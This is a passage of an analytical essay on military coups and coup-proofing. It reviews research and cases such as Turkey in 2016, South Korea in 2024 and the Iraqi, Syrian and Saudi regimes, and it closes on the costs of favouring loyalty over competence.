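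Both results fit the coordination account but don't rule out the battle account. A reviewer in Australian Outlook points out that higher rank may simply bring more military force. Albrecht and colleagues count chiefs of staff and heads of the army as insiders, and these officers have both the connections and the troops.

Singh's case studies of seven coups and coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 can show more about why officers chose as they did. In 1967 the plotters created what he calls a "fog of coup", and senior officers who could not tell how much support the plotters had were reluctant to resist. The attempt failed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted the plotters and arrested them. Singh counts this as evidence for his theory because such a small group came so close to succeeding. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*,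 replies that loyalty prevailed over the plotters' messaging in the end. Both readings are reasonable, because confusion kept most officers waiting and the few who acted were enough to stop the coup.

Junior officers sometimes win. In June 1979 Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings and a group of young officers overthrew Ghana's military government under General Fred Akuffo. Rabinowitz has more doubts about the 1975 case, in which Ignatius Acheampong, Ghana's ruler at the time, removed middle-ranking officers and concentrated power in his own hands. She considers this an ordinary purge, and if she is right, it is weak evidence of how officers behave in a coup.

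Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country, and that Singh's data begin in 1950. The data therefore leave out the revolt of February 1936, when junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo and killed several political and military leaders. Army leaders were divided, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the revolt down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Officers regarded the emperor as divine, so nobody of importance could go on supporting the rebels.

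Orbach concludes that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows. The Tokyo revolt is still compatible with coordination, since after the emperor's order every officer knew what the others would do, but they knew it because of a shared belief. Singh is probably right that an officer asks who will win, but wrong to infer that ideology is unimportant, because the answer may depend on what the officer thinks his colleagues believe.

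Coup attempts are about as likely to succeed as to fail. The dissertation *Coups and Regimes* uses the data of Powell and Thyne, who call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. It counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245, or 49.9 percent, succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which also includes coups by rebels and other civilians, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of 54 percent. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. If we count those as failures, the rate falls to 41 percent.

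These figures don't give the odds for an average group of discontented officers. *Coups and Regimes* notes that plotters choose their moment carefully and tend to act when they expect to win. Many others presumably give up because they doubt that anyone will join them, so they don't appear in the data.

### Turkey, July 2016

On the evening of July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Prosecutors later charged 99 of the country's 356 generals and admirals, though Hale cautions that not all of them were necessarily guilty. The plotters apparently assumed that the highest commanders would join them. They seized Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, and asked him to read their statement on television, but he testified that he refused. The commander of the Istanbul-based First Army also stayed loyal.

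Shortly before midnight, a newsreader at the state broadcaster announced at gunpoint that the armed forces had taken over. The statement named no leader. Soon afterwards Erdoğan appeared on a private channel through a phone that a journalist held up to the camera. He said that the rebels were a minority of the armed forces and called people into the streets. Hale thinks this was almost certainly the turning point. Opposition party leaders condemned the coup, crowds confronted the tanks, and by about six in the morning tank crews in Istanbul were surrendering to the police.

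In the 2016 interview, Singh said that most officers in a coup are "sitting in the middle" and that the Turkish plotters had failed to convince them. The plotters surrendered quickly even though they still had tanks and aircraft, which supports his view. But the other accounts also partly explain the failure. Hale argues that the plotters had too few forces for what they attempted and had to start early because the authorities had begun to uncover the plot. According to SETA's *July 15 Revisited*, the political scientist Koçak agrees that coordination broke down but thinks the lack of support in society mattered most.

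The crowds in Turkey are evidence against one of Singh's narrower conclusions, that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup. Many conscripts fired into the air instead of at civilians, and some handed over their weapons. Protesters took back the state broadcaster's studios. They probably helped to defeat the coup by obstructing it and by showing undecided officers that it had not yet won.

We can't tell how much each of these things mattered without knowing what officers believed that night, before the outcome was clear. Otherwise we could explain any failed coup by saying that officers expected it to fail. Much of the evidence comes from trials, where defendants and witnesses had strong reasons to adjust their stories. RUSI's *A Coup to End Coups in Turkey?* also warned that Erdoğan's government had an interest in controlling the account of the coup.

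### South Korea, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol was an elected president, but like a dictator he needed soldiers to carry out his orders. At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, he declared martial law and banned all political activity. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, which had the constitutional authority to demand an end to martial law. I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, reports that about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances and more than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight. Some lawmakers climbed over the walls to get in. The Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon gave way about six hours after declaring it.

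Yoon's attempt was a self-coup, ordered from the top of the chain of command, where Singh finds coups are most likely to succeed. When a ruler faces a coup, officers who wait usually help the plotters, because the ruler needs someone to rescue him. But Yoon needed his forces to stop a vote, so their hesitation hurt him. Soldiers and police carried out his orders half-heartedly and some actively resisted, according to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) gives lower-ranking soldiers much of the credit for stopping him.

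Their motives are harder to establish. The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024) describes officers who resisted orders they considered unconstitutional, which sounds more like acting on conviction than guessing who would win. These motives are hard to separate, because an officer who thinks an order is plainly illegal also has reason to expect that his colleagues will resist it and that a court may punish those who obey.

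In South Korea that expectation was realistic. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty on appeal, and the ruling is due on January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). A dictator's officers can't count on an independent court to protect them if they refuse an order, so they have more reason to obey unless they expect him to fall.

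## Coup-proofing: the methods and whether they work

Coup-proofing has to begin well before the night of a coup, when it is too late for a ruler to influence what his officers expect of one another. It can aim either to deter an attempt or to make one fail. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, described how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this, and much later research starts from his account.

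Coup-proofing differs from repression of the public because its targets work for the regime. Hafez al-Assad, for example, kept an armoured division under a trusted commander near Damascus to protect himself against his other generals, whereas the Syrian forces that fired on demonstrators in 2011 were repressing the public. The same secret police may do both.

Coup-proofing also differs from civilian control of the army, which Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, describes as the army's subordination to civilian leaders in every area of policy. A general who has seized power can coup-proof his regime against his fellow officers even though civilians don't control the army. A democracy may need no special guard because its officers accept that voters choose the government. Coup-proofing and civilian control can still involve similar measures. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, recounts that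 within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, the United States had cut the Continental Army to 700 men. It soon left only 80 privates to guard the stores at Fort Pitt and West Point, with no officer above captain. American leaders feared that a standing army would endanger republican government, whereas a dictator weakens his army to protect his own position.

A coup succeeds only if somebody wants it, the plotters plan it in secret, enough officers join or stand aside at the same moment, and the plotters overcome anyone who resists. Each coup-proofing method mainly blocks one of these steps.

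| Method | Step it mainly blocks | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Posts for relatives or members of the ruler's tribe or sect | Motive | They expect to fall with him |
| Pay and business privileges | Motive | A successor might take them away |
| Overlapping security agencies | Secret planning | If one agency hides a plot, a rival may report it |
| Technical training for regular officers | Secret planning | They see how many units a coup needs, so they must tell more people |
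| Rotation of commanders | Coordination | Officers and troops have too little time to build trust |
| Parallel forces | Victory | Some armed men have reason to fight the plotters |
| Foreign guards | Victory | They have few local allies to join |

Middle Eastern rulers had good reason to learn these methods. According to Quinlivan, there were 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. He counts fifteen successful coups in Syria alone between 1949 and 1970, more than most lists give. But Hafez al-Assad, who took power in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were still in office when Quinlivan wrote.

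### Relatives, tribes and sects

All three regimes kept the posts that mattered most in a coup for people with family, religious or tribal ties to the ruler. They recruited more widely for other state posts because the trusted groups were small. The figures below are Quinlivan's, and the military ones are for 1998.

| Country | Trusted group and its share of the population | Regular ground forces | Main parallel forces |
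|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Al-Saud family, 0.2% | 9 brigades | National Guard, 8 brigades |
| Iraq | Saddam's tribe, 0.1%; Sunni Arabs, 20% | 18 divisions | Republican Guard, 6 divisions; Special Republican Guard, 4 brigades; Special Forces, 2 brigades |
| Syria | Alawis, 12% | 9 divisions | Republican Guard, 1 division; Special Forces, 1 division |

Quinlivan estimates how much of a country's security forces such a group can fill. Of every 1,000 Syrians, 120 are Alawi, and 11.4 percent of Syrians are men aged 20 to 39. If every Alawi man of that age joined the security forces, they would number 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people, but controlling a population in an internal conflict can take as many as 20. The Alawis could therefore police Syria in fairly quiet times, but they could not also fill the army. Saddam's tribe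 was far too small to do either.

Saudi Arabia's founder, Ibn Saud, married into allied families and those of defeated opponents, which also let him monitor them. In Iraq, three of the five men who led the country after the Baath Party's 1968 coup came from the town of Tikrit. The party found this so embarrassing that in 1976 it banned public figures from using surnames that revealed their tribe, clan or home town. Party files still recorded each member's tribe, and Saddam used them to put trusted men in important posts and sideline those he doubted.

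A minority that has served a ruler may support him more from fear of his successors than from affection. When Britain ruled Iraq, it recruited soldiers from the Assyrian Christian minority. In the summer of 1933, soon after independence, Iraqi forces massacred Assyrians. The same fear gives members of a ruling sect a strong reason to oppose any coup that would bring another group to power.

A ruler's relatives and members of his sect have less to fear from a coup led by one of their own. In Syria, Alawi, Druze and Isma'ili officers first combined against others and then turned on one another, and by 1970 Alawis held almost all the main positions. That year Hafez al-Assad, an Alawi, overthrew Salah Jadid, another Alawi, and in 1984 Hafez's own brother threatened his rule. Saddam Hussein married two of his daughters to important officials, but both sons-in-law later defected and were killed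 after they returned. Kinship therefore protects a ruler better against the fall of the whole regime than against a relative who wants his job.

### Forces outside the army

Counterbalancing is the form of coup-proofing in which a ruler uses parallel forces, armed bodies outside the army's command such as a presidential guard or militia, to check the army. In Quinlivan's account, a parallel force has to be able to fight whatever disloyal units are near the palace, but it doesn't have to match the army in size or be able to win a civil war. It therefore needs heavy weapons, a base close to the capital and a chain of command that bypasses the defence ministry.

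The Saudi National Guard draws on the tribes that stayed loyal to Ibn Saud in 1929, when some of his own religious warriors revolted. In the 1970s the government decided to station the regular army in purpose-built towns near the borders. It put the larger Guard units at Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il, between the army and the capital. Air force pilots commonly get limited fuel for training flights, which restricts how far they can fly.

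When Saddam Hussein made Iraq's parallel force, the Republican Guard, large enough to win battles, he could no longer fill it only with men he trusted. At the start of the war with Iran in 1980, the Guard was a single large brigade, which Saddam had been filling with men from Tikrit. In 1987, fearing defeat, he and his commanders decided to turn it into an attacking force, and it grew to 28 brigades. Tikrit could not supply that many men, so the Guard took competent soldiers from the regular army and drafted college students. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam created a Special Republican Guard to protect him from other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard.

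The Defence Companies, which Rifat al-Assad used against his brother Hafez in 1984, were also a parallel force. Hafez had created them to guard airfields and government buildings around Damascus, and by 1984 their four brigades were the largest force in the city. The president's other guards stopped Rifat. On the night of February 26, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard deployed in Damascus, supported by part of the 3rd Armoured Division. On March 30 Rifat sent in his own troops. Meanwhile, the religious leaders of one Alawi community reportedly told their followers to leave his units. Rifat gave way after meeting Hafez face to face. Hafez then reduced the Defence Companies to an ordinary army division and cut their pay to the army's rates.

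Other rulers had no second guard to call on. General Tchiani, who overthrew Niger's president in 2023, commanded the presidential guard. Brice Oligui Nguema, who took power in Gabon a month later, led the Republican Guard.

Rulers have long used foreign guards to deal with this problem. Byzantine emperors recruited the Varangian Guard from Scandinavia and later from England. A foreigner has few friends among the local nobles or generals, cannot easily claim the throne and depends on the ruler for his pay. But he can still help someone else take power. In the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs in Iraq relied on Turkish soldiers, many of them bought as slaves in Central Asia. In 861 some of these soldiers killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil. The next four caliphs reigned for a total of nine years, while factions of Turkish officers fought over who should rule.

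### Agencies that watch each other

In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the Baath Party's security chief, tried to overthrow Iraq's government. The attempt was badly organised and had little political support, but it almost succeeded because he was the regime's only security chief. Iraq then created several agencies with overlapping duties and kept reshuffling them. One of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of the army.

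Quinlivan compares this arrangement to a market in which many agencies sell security to one demanding buyer. Suppose each agency has a 50 percent chance of discovering a plot. With three agencies working separately, the chance that at least one discovers it is 87.5 percent. If the head of one agency is part of the plot, the chance that at least one of the other two discovers it is still 75 percent, whereas a ruler who relied on that agency alone would have no chance of discovering it.

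The ruler must also hear from each agency directly, or a single adviser could decide what reaches him. Syria had at least nine agencies, but an observer quoted by Quinlivan said that perhaps only three or four security chiefs had the right to telephone Hafez al-Assad. In Saudi Arabia, the interior ministry runs the ordinary and secret police, while the National Guard has its own internal security troops and the religious police are independent.

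Many security officers also cannot easily change sides when a ruler falls, because they have tortured and killed for him. A journalist reported that when Kurdish rebels captured an Iraqi prison in 1991, none of the 300 secret policemen and guards defending it survived.

### Training, rotation and money

Quinlivan argues that training the regular army well can help prevent coups because skilled officers, though they should be better at staging coups, also understand the risks better. They see that they may have to defeat the guard units around the palace, so they want more troops on their side and a detailed plan, which means telling more people. If each person has a 3 percent chance of giving the plot away, the chance of keeping it secret is 74 percent with ten people but only 22 percent with fifty.

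Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria all built military schools, from cadet academies to staff colleges, but tried to give officers technical skill without letting them develop loyalty to the army as an institution. This kind of training is the least certain of Quinlivan's five elements. He supports it with reasoning but gives no example of officers who dropped a plot because their training had made them cautious. Jin notes that scholars also dispute the older idea that professional soldiers stay out of politics.

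Rotating commanders is a simpler way to keep officers from acting together. In 960 the troops of a Chinese general, Zhao Kuangyin, proclaimed him emperor, and he founded the Song dynasty. He and his successors regularly moved units between posts so that soldiers would not become attached to their generals. A new commander doesn't know which of his officers would join him in a coup, and asking them is dangerous.

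All of this costs money, and money also reduces the motive for a coup. Ibn Saud rewarded loyal tribes with gold and rifles long before anyone found oil in his kingdom. Oil later paid for subsidies, many of which reach the tribes through the National Guard. Iraq also had oil, and both governments could give something to many groups beyond the ruler's own.

Syria had less to spend, so Hafez al-Assad's government used privileges instead. It controlled import licences, which could be very valuable because the country imported both essentials and luxuries. Security officials also profited from smuggling across the Lebanese border, which the government could monitor. They would lose this income if they lost their posts. Quinlivan thinks the government's occasional campaigns against corruption aimed only to limit such dealings. Privileges of this kind also help a ruler because an officer who has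 grown rich illegally is easy to prosecute.

### Does counterbalancing stop coups?

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, many observers expected the army to overthrow Saddam within months. Some regular units did rebel around Basra, and much of the Shiite population joined them, but Baghdad stayed quiet and no coup followed. At least two Republican Guard brigades had stayed in or near the capital. Quinlivan also points out that many residents owed their jobs to the regime, which kept supplying food. We cannot determine from Iraq alone how much the guards mattered.

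Choosing three long-lived regimes also leaves out any rulers who counterbalanced their armies and still fell. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) points out that many earlier studies share this problem because they examined rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power. She therefore compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and the memoirs of coup participants. The data record who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was based.

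De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but that these rulers did not face fewer attempts. The odds of an attempt went up in the year after a ruler created a new security force.

De Bruin considers two reasons why attempts might fail more often. The commanders of separate forces seldom meet, so they may find it hard to coordinate a coup. Members of the parallel force may also have reason to resist one. She examined sixteen coup attempts, four of them successful, and found much more evidence of resistance than of coordination problems. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* explains why the guards might resist. Plotters would be tempted to disband the old ruler's guard in case he used it to fight his way back. Because of the commitment problem, the guards cannot rely on the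 plotters' promise to keep them on.

The invented payoffs used earlier for an undecided officer show how much this could matter. An ordinary officer's payoff from joining a successful coup was 1, and he would join if he thought success was more than 60 percent likely. Suppose a guard officer expects the new rulers to disband his unit even if he helps them, so his payoff from joining a successful coup is −0.5. He will join only if he thinks success is at least 86 percent likely. Army officers who know this will expect a fight, and some will decide that the coup will fail.

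More frequent coup attempts raise a ruler's risk of being overthrown, while a lower success rate reduces it. De Bruin's findings don't by themselves show which effect is larger, but an example with invented numbers shows how the balance can change over time. A ruler without a parallel force faces a 4 percent chance of an attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed, so his risk of falling to a coup is 2 percent a year. Creating such a force lowers the success rate to 30 percent but doubles the chance of an attempt in the first year. His risk rises to 2.4 percent that year, then falls to 1.2 percent a year. Over ten years, his chance of falling to a coup drops from 18 to 12 percent, even with the riskier first year.

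The kind of force a ruler creates also seems to matter. De Bruin found that new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Her case studies only partly match these results. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and kept power, while Modibo Keïta of Mali, who relied on a popular militia, lost power in a coup. But Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana also lost power in a coup, and he had created a presidential guard, a type of force that showed no significant effect in her statistics.

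The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. De Bruin argues that soldiers attempt coups because they resent new rivals, but she accepts that her data cannot rule out that rulers create new forces because they already fear a coup, and that some of those coups then happen anyway. The differences between types of force don't settle this, since a frightened ruler might choose a militia because he can raise one quickly.

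Reverse causation is less of a concern for De Bruin's finding about coup success. If rulers in trouble are more likely to counterbalance, we would expect coup attempts against rulers who counterbalance to succeed more often, but they succeed less often. De Bruin also checked whether army size could explain the result and found that it was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success.

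When a parallel force resists a coup, the two sides may go to war. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but De Bruin finds that they are more likely to where such a force exists. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. Her findings concern traditional military coups, mostly in countries where the norm against them is weaker than in the United States, so we can infer little from them about a ruler who carries out a self-coup.

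### Why other studies find something different

Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, and Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, addressed the same two questions as De Bruin but reached answers that differ from hers and from each other's. The table draws on Jin's description of Powell's results.

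| Study | Period | Effect on coup attempts | Effect on their success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | 1961–2000 | Fewer where there are paramilitary forces; no clear effect from the number of ground forces | Same pattern |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | 1975–1999 | Fewer up to about two equally strong forces, then possibly more | No clear support |
| De Bruin | Fifty years | No fewer; more in the year after a new force appears | Less likely |

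Powell used a statistical model that first estimates what leads to a coup attempt and then what makes attempts succeed. The model accounts for plotters choosing when to act.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Researchers usually use the effective number of ground forces, which takes size into account. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each force's share of all troops. An army of 90,000 and a guard of 10,000 count as about 1.2 forces, while two forces of 50,000 count as 2. A small guard next to the palace barely changes this number, though it may decide the outcome of a coup. De Bruin instead identifies forces positioned to stop one.

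Böhmelt and Pilster explain the turning point at two by polarisation. Two equal forces can block each other, but when there are several forces of similar size, no single opponent stands in the way of a coup. If we treat all brigades or divisions as equal and leave out the smallest units, Quinlivan's figures give an effective number of about 2.0 for Saudi Arabia, 1.6 for Iraq and 1.5 for Syria. None of the three is past the turning point. But three regimes that survived are weak support for the theory, and Hafez al-Assad was lucky in 1984 to have more than one parallel force.

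The effect of a parallel force may also change as it ages. If soldiers resent a new guard but later come to accept or fear it, a study of the year after its creation will find more coups, while one that compares countries with long-established guards may find fewer.

Researchers disagree about whether raising or cutting military spending counts as coup-proofing. Powell counts generous spending on soldiers because it makes them less willing to rebel, though he also expected it to make any coup they did attempt more likely to succeed. Jin instead counts spending cuts, on the grounds that they leave soldiers less able to rebel. Jin's measure combines several indicators, including the number of security forces, purges and the share of cabinet posts held by civilians, for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. Combining indicators is useful because rulers usually combine methods, but if higher pay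 prevents some coups and lower budgets prevent others, a single scale will hide the difference.

Rulers also choose when to counterbalance. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines whether timing and the effects of failed coups explain how dictators split up their forces without provoking the army. This resembles Sudduth's argument that rulers purge when their rivals are temporarily weak. After the failed coup of 2016, for instance, Erdoğan could remove officers on a scale that might have provoked a coup a month earlier. If rulers often wait for such moments, creating a new force may appear safe in the data because the army was too weak to object.

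Some rulers may copy one another's methods. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster suggest in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects* that a ruler pays attention to what governments with similar institutions or a similar history of coups are doing. They may be copying a method not shown to suit their own armies.

### Including insiders or removing them

A ruler can also try to prevent coups by giving insiders a share in decisions. *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies* (Bove and Rivera, 2015) compares this approach with purges in 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004. It counts 134 successful coups and leaves out failed ones, because governments often invent or exaggerate plots.

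The risk of a coup was almost seven times higher in autocracies without an elected legislature than in those with one. Bove and Rivera suggest that powerful insiders can use a legislature to bargain over policy, and that those who want a freer system can pursue it there without a coup. The ruler also learns from the legislature who is unhappy. Purges were associated with a higher risk of coups, and the risk rose with the number of purges.

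Legislatures and purges also helped to predict coups. Bove and Rivera scored their model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen year with a coup as riskier than a randomly chosen year without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Their full model scored 0.849, compared with 0.777 without legislatures and 0.754 without either legislatures or purges. Leaving out military spending per soldier lowered the score by only 0.004, although autocracies that spent more per soldier had significantly fewer coups. Autocracies with larger armies also had fewer coups.

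The link between elected legislatures and fewer coups may reflect rulers' existing strength, since a ruler who expects a coup soon is unlikely to hold elections. Bove and Rivera partly addressed this problem by using the legislature's status one, two and three years earlier, and the result held. That rules out the possibility that the link appears only because officers close parliament after a coup, but a ruler could have been secure for longer than three years. Eighteen percent of the coups, including those in Thailand in 1957 and El Salvador in 1961, still happened in countries with an elected legislature and no recorded purges.

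The finding about purges is less secure. It rests on counts of events reported in *The New York Times*, which include the jailing of opponents who had never belonged to the regime. Sudduth, who recorded only purges of officers and security chiefs, found that rulers purge more when the risk of a coup is low. Both results can be true, because a ruler may remove one general at a safe moment and still frighten the others, who act later, when they are stronger. In Bove and Rivera's data, purges from the previous year had no clear effect, while those from two and three years earlier did, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

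### Buying time

Coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer as rulers there improved their defences. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht finds this decline in data from 1950 to 2013, but he also finds that a ruler's risk of being overthrown in a coup at some point during his time in office stayed the same.

These findings are compatible because reigns became longer. Suppose 30 percent of rulers eventually fall to a coup. If each reign lasts three years, a country will have ten rulers in thirty years and about three coups. If coup-proofing lets one man rule for all thirty years, his reign still has a 30 percent chance of ending in a coup, but the country will average only 0.3 coups over the same period.

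Most rulers would accept that bargain, so "myth" is a strong word for it. Albrecht himself writes that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives the ruler more time. His argument is stronger against the idea that a regime is safe from coups because it has gone decades without one. Officers may still want to remove the ruler and be waiting for a better chance.

According to Albrecht, plotters in coup-proofed autocracies strike either immediately after power changes hands or when a ruler has stayed so long that he is a lame duck. Selectorate theory would predict both, since supporters are least sure of their future income under a new ruler or an ageing one. Hosni Mubarak was 82 and had ruled Egypt for almost thirty years when his generals pressed him to quit.

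## What coup-proofing costs: weak armies, poor advice and civil war

A ruler who keeps his officers apart to prevent a coup also makes it harder for them to fight a war together. He also faces a loyalty-competence trade-off, because able subordinates serve him better but are also better able to overthrow or abandon him. If he appoints people for their loyalty, he often has to accept less capable ones.

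### Why a ruler may prefer a mediocre adviser

Egorov and Sonin modelled the trade-off between loyalty and competence in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Viziers were the chief ministers of Muslim rulers. The vizier in the model doesn't want the throne, but he can betray the ruler to an enemy who does. An able vizier is better at judging the enemy's strength, and therefore when betrayal would benefit him. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), they use a four-step version of the model.

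1. The ruler appoints an adviser and decides how able a man he wants. The abler the adviser, the more often he judges correctly whether the ruler is vulnerable.
2. The adviser tells the ruler that he is vulnerable or that he is safe. He may lie.
3. The ruler decides whether to take a costly precaution. He loses power only if he is vulnerable and has not taken it.
4. A ruler who survives rewards an adviser who told the truth. If the ruler falls, an adviser who lied to him may do well under the new one.

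Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruler is vulnerable in one year out of five. An honest adviser earns 1. An adviser who hides a danger earns 3 if the ruler falls and loses 1 if the ruler survives and finds out. The adviser therefore lies if he thinks the chance that the ruler is vulnerable is above 50 percent.

An adviser who is right 95 percent of the time can be 83 percent sure when he concludes that the ruler is vulnerable, so he lies. An adviser who is right only 70 percent of the time can be just 37 percent sure, because he is usually wrong when he reaches that conclusion, so he tells the truth. The able adviser tells the ruler every year that he is safe, and the ruler has a 20 percent chance of falling. That chance drops to 6 percent with the mediocre adviser.

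An able adviser who always told the truth would cut the risk to 1 percent. To get one, the ruler would have to raise the reward for honesty from 1 to about 2.3, and the adviser would have to believe that he would really pay it. (An able adviser with nothing to gain from betrayal would remove the trade-off, which is one attraction of using AI.)

At the original reward, the more vulnerable the ruler is, the less able his adviser has to be.

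| Chance that the ruler is vulnerable | Most accurate adviser who stays loyal | Ruler's yearly risk of falling | Chance of a needless precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 20% | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| 30% | 70% | 9% | 21% |

A ruler who is vulnerable three times as often is nine times as likely to fall, because he also gets worse advice.

A ruler also can't see whether his adviser secretly favours the opposition. If an opposition victory were worth 7 to the adviser instead of 3, a ruler who was vulnerable one year in five could trust only an adviser who was right at most 57 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A frightened ruler may therefore choose someone who knows too little to betray him.

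One of the two economists called the original a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is no use for precise forecasts (*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, The Moscow Times, 2013). The model also leaves out subordinates who want to rule. *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, by Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, models a deputy who can attempt a coup himself. In this model, an able deputy brings in more money for the ruler, but he is also more dangerous and has more reason to attempt a coup.

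### When able people rise

Rulers do promote able people, though some can do so more safely than others. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* summarises the newer model's predictions. An incompetent ruler may do best without a regular deputy, since he would have to pay too much to prevent a coup. Idi Amin had no such deputy and often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers choose someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A very able ruler can risk an able deputy, and Kemal Atatürk relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years as president of Turkey. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because we tend to judge a ruler's ability partly by whether his deputies stayed loyal.

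The kind of threat leaders face also affects which officers they promote. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) uses data on more than 10,000 appointments of over 1,200 Chinese officers. China's leaders generally promoted officers with both professional experience and career ties to a top leader. After military incidents around Taiwan raised tension with the United States in the late 1990s, the share of generals on the party's Central Committee who had seen combat rose from 6 to 23 percent. Around the protests and leadership splits of 1987 and 1989, and around the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012, the share with ties to a top leader rose from 21 to 39 percent.

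Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced Mattingly's main results, but the effect of domestic threats changed in size and even in direction when they used other methods to decide which years were threatening. The effect of foreign threats usually kept its direction. Combat experience is also a rough measure of ability. China last fought a major war in 1979, so the number of veterans among its generals depends partly on when the men who fought in it reached the top ranks.

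Lee and Schuler (2019) argue that autocrats fear political competence but have little reason to fear technical competence. A finance minister who understands bond markets is harmless without a political following. Nikookalamyaghoubi (2025), in *The Autocrat's Dilemma*, similarly argues that autocrats prefer technically competent ministers when the threat is foreign and loyal ones when it is internal. The distinction between technical and political competence is harder to apply to generals, because the technical skill of moving troops quickly and secretly is useful in both battles and coups.

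A competent army may endanger a dictator even if it never attempts a coup. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save him from an uprising. On this argument, he can count on such an army only against a radical movement that would destroy the officers along with him.

### Armies that cannot fight together

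Most research on the harm done by coup-proofing concerns war. In *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, Talmadge (2011) asks why some dictators' armies fight well while others with similar resources fight badly. She argues that an army fights best if the ruler promotes officers for their skill, requires hard training, lets field commanders make decisions and encourages units to share information. Rulers who fear a coup tend to do the opposite in all four areas.

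Talmadge compares warring countries that were otherwise similar. North and South Vietnam had similar populations and levels of development, and the South also received enormous American aid. But South Vietnam's leaders ran most of their army to protect themselves from coups, and it fought poorly. They ran the 1st Division differently, and in battle it was almost indistinguishable from the North's forces. This comparison within one army is useful because its units had the same government, culture and ally.

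Saddam Hussein discouraged Iraq's army and air force from communicating because together they could have staged a coup. In 1984, Iranian forces built a 17-kilometre pontoon bridge in the southern marshes, and Iraqi aircraft did nothing to stop them. In May 1986, Saddam ordered troops to seize Mehran, an Iranian border town. The commander there, General Tawfiq, wanted to take the heights above the town, but Saddam refused because that would have required elite units he needed to defend Baghdad. Iran then took the heights and attacked. Tawfiq's request for air support had to go through Baghdad, and by the time approval came, his men had retreated. Saddam recalled him and probably had him executed.

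Iraq's generals blamed Saddam's interference for this defeat and for the loss of the Faw peninsula that February. He then changed how he ran the Republican Guard but left the rest of the army much as it was. The Guard improved noticeably within a year, and in 1988 it won the series of quick victories that ended the war. Talmadge (2013) finds in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* that Saddam changed his policies again after the war as he reassessed the threats he faced, and that Iraq fought badly in 1991 and 2003.

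In the first battles of the Iran-Iraq War, Iran's regular army, which had trained with Americans under the Shah, performed better than the volunteers whom the clerics had recruited. But Iran's leaders mistakenly credited the volunteers and pushed the regulars aside. In August 1986, Ayatollah Khomeini removed the regular army officer who had planned the capture of Faw.

Iraq's recovery had other causes. Iraq had more and better weapons than Iran and used poison gas, and by 1988 Iran had lost perhaps 50,000 men in a single failed campaign for Basra. The Guard had also taken many of the best recruits. It is therefore hard to say how much Saddam's new policies contributed, although Iraq had been better armed for years and had not been able to use its weapons well.

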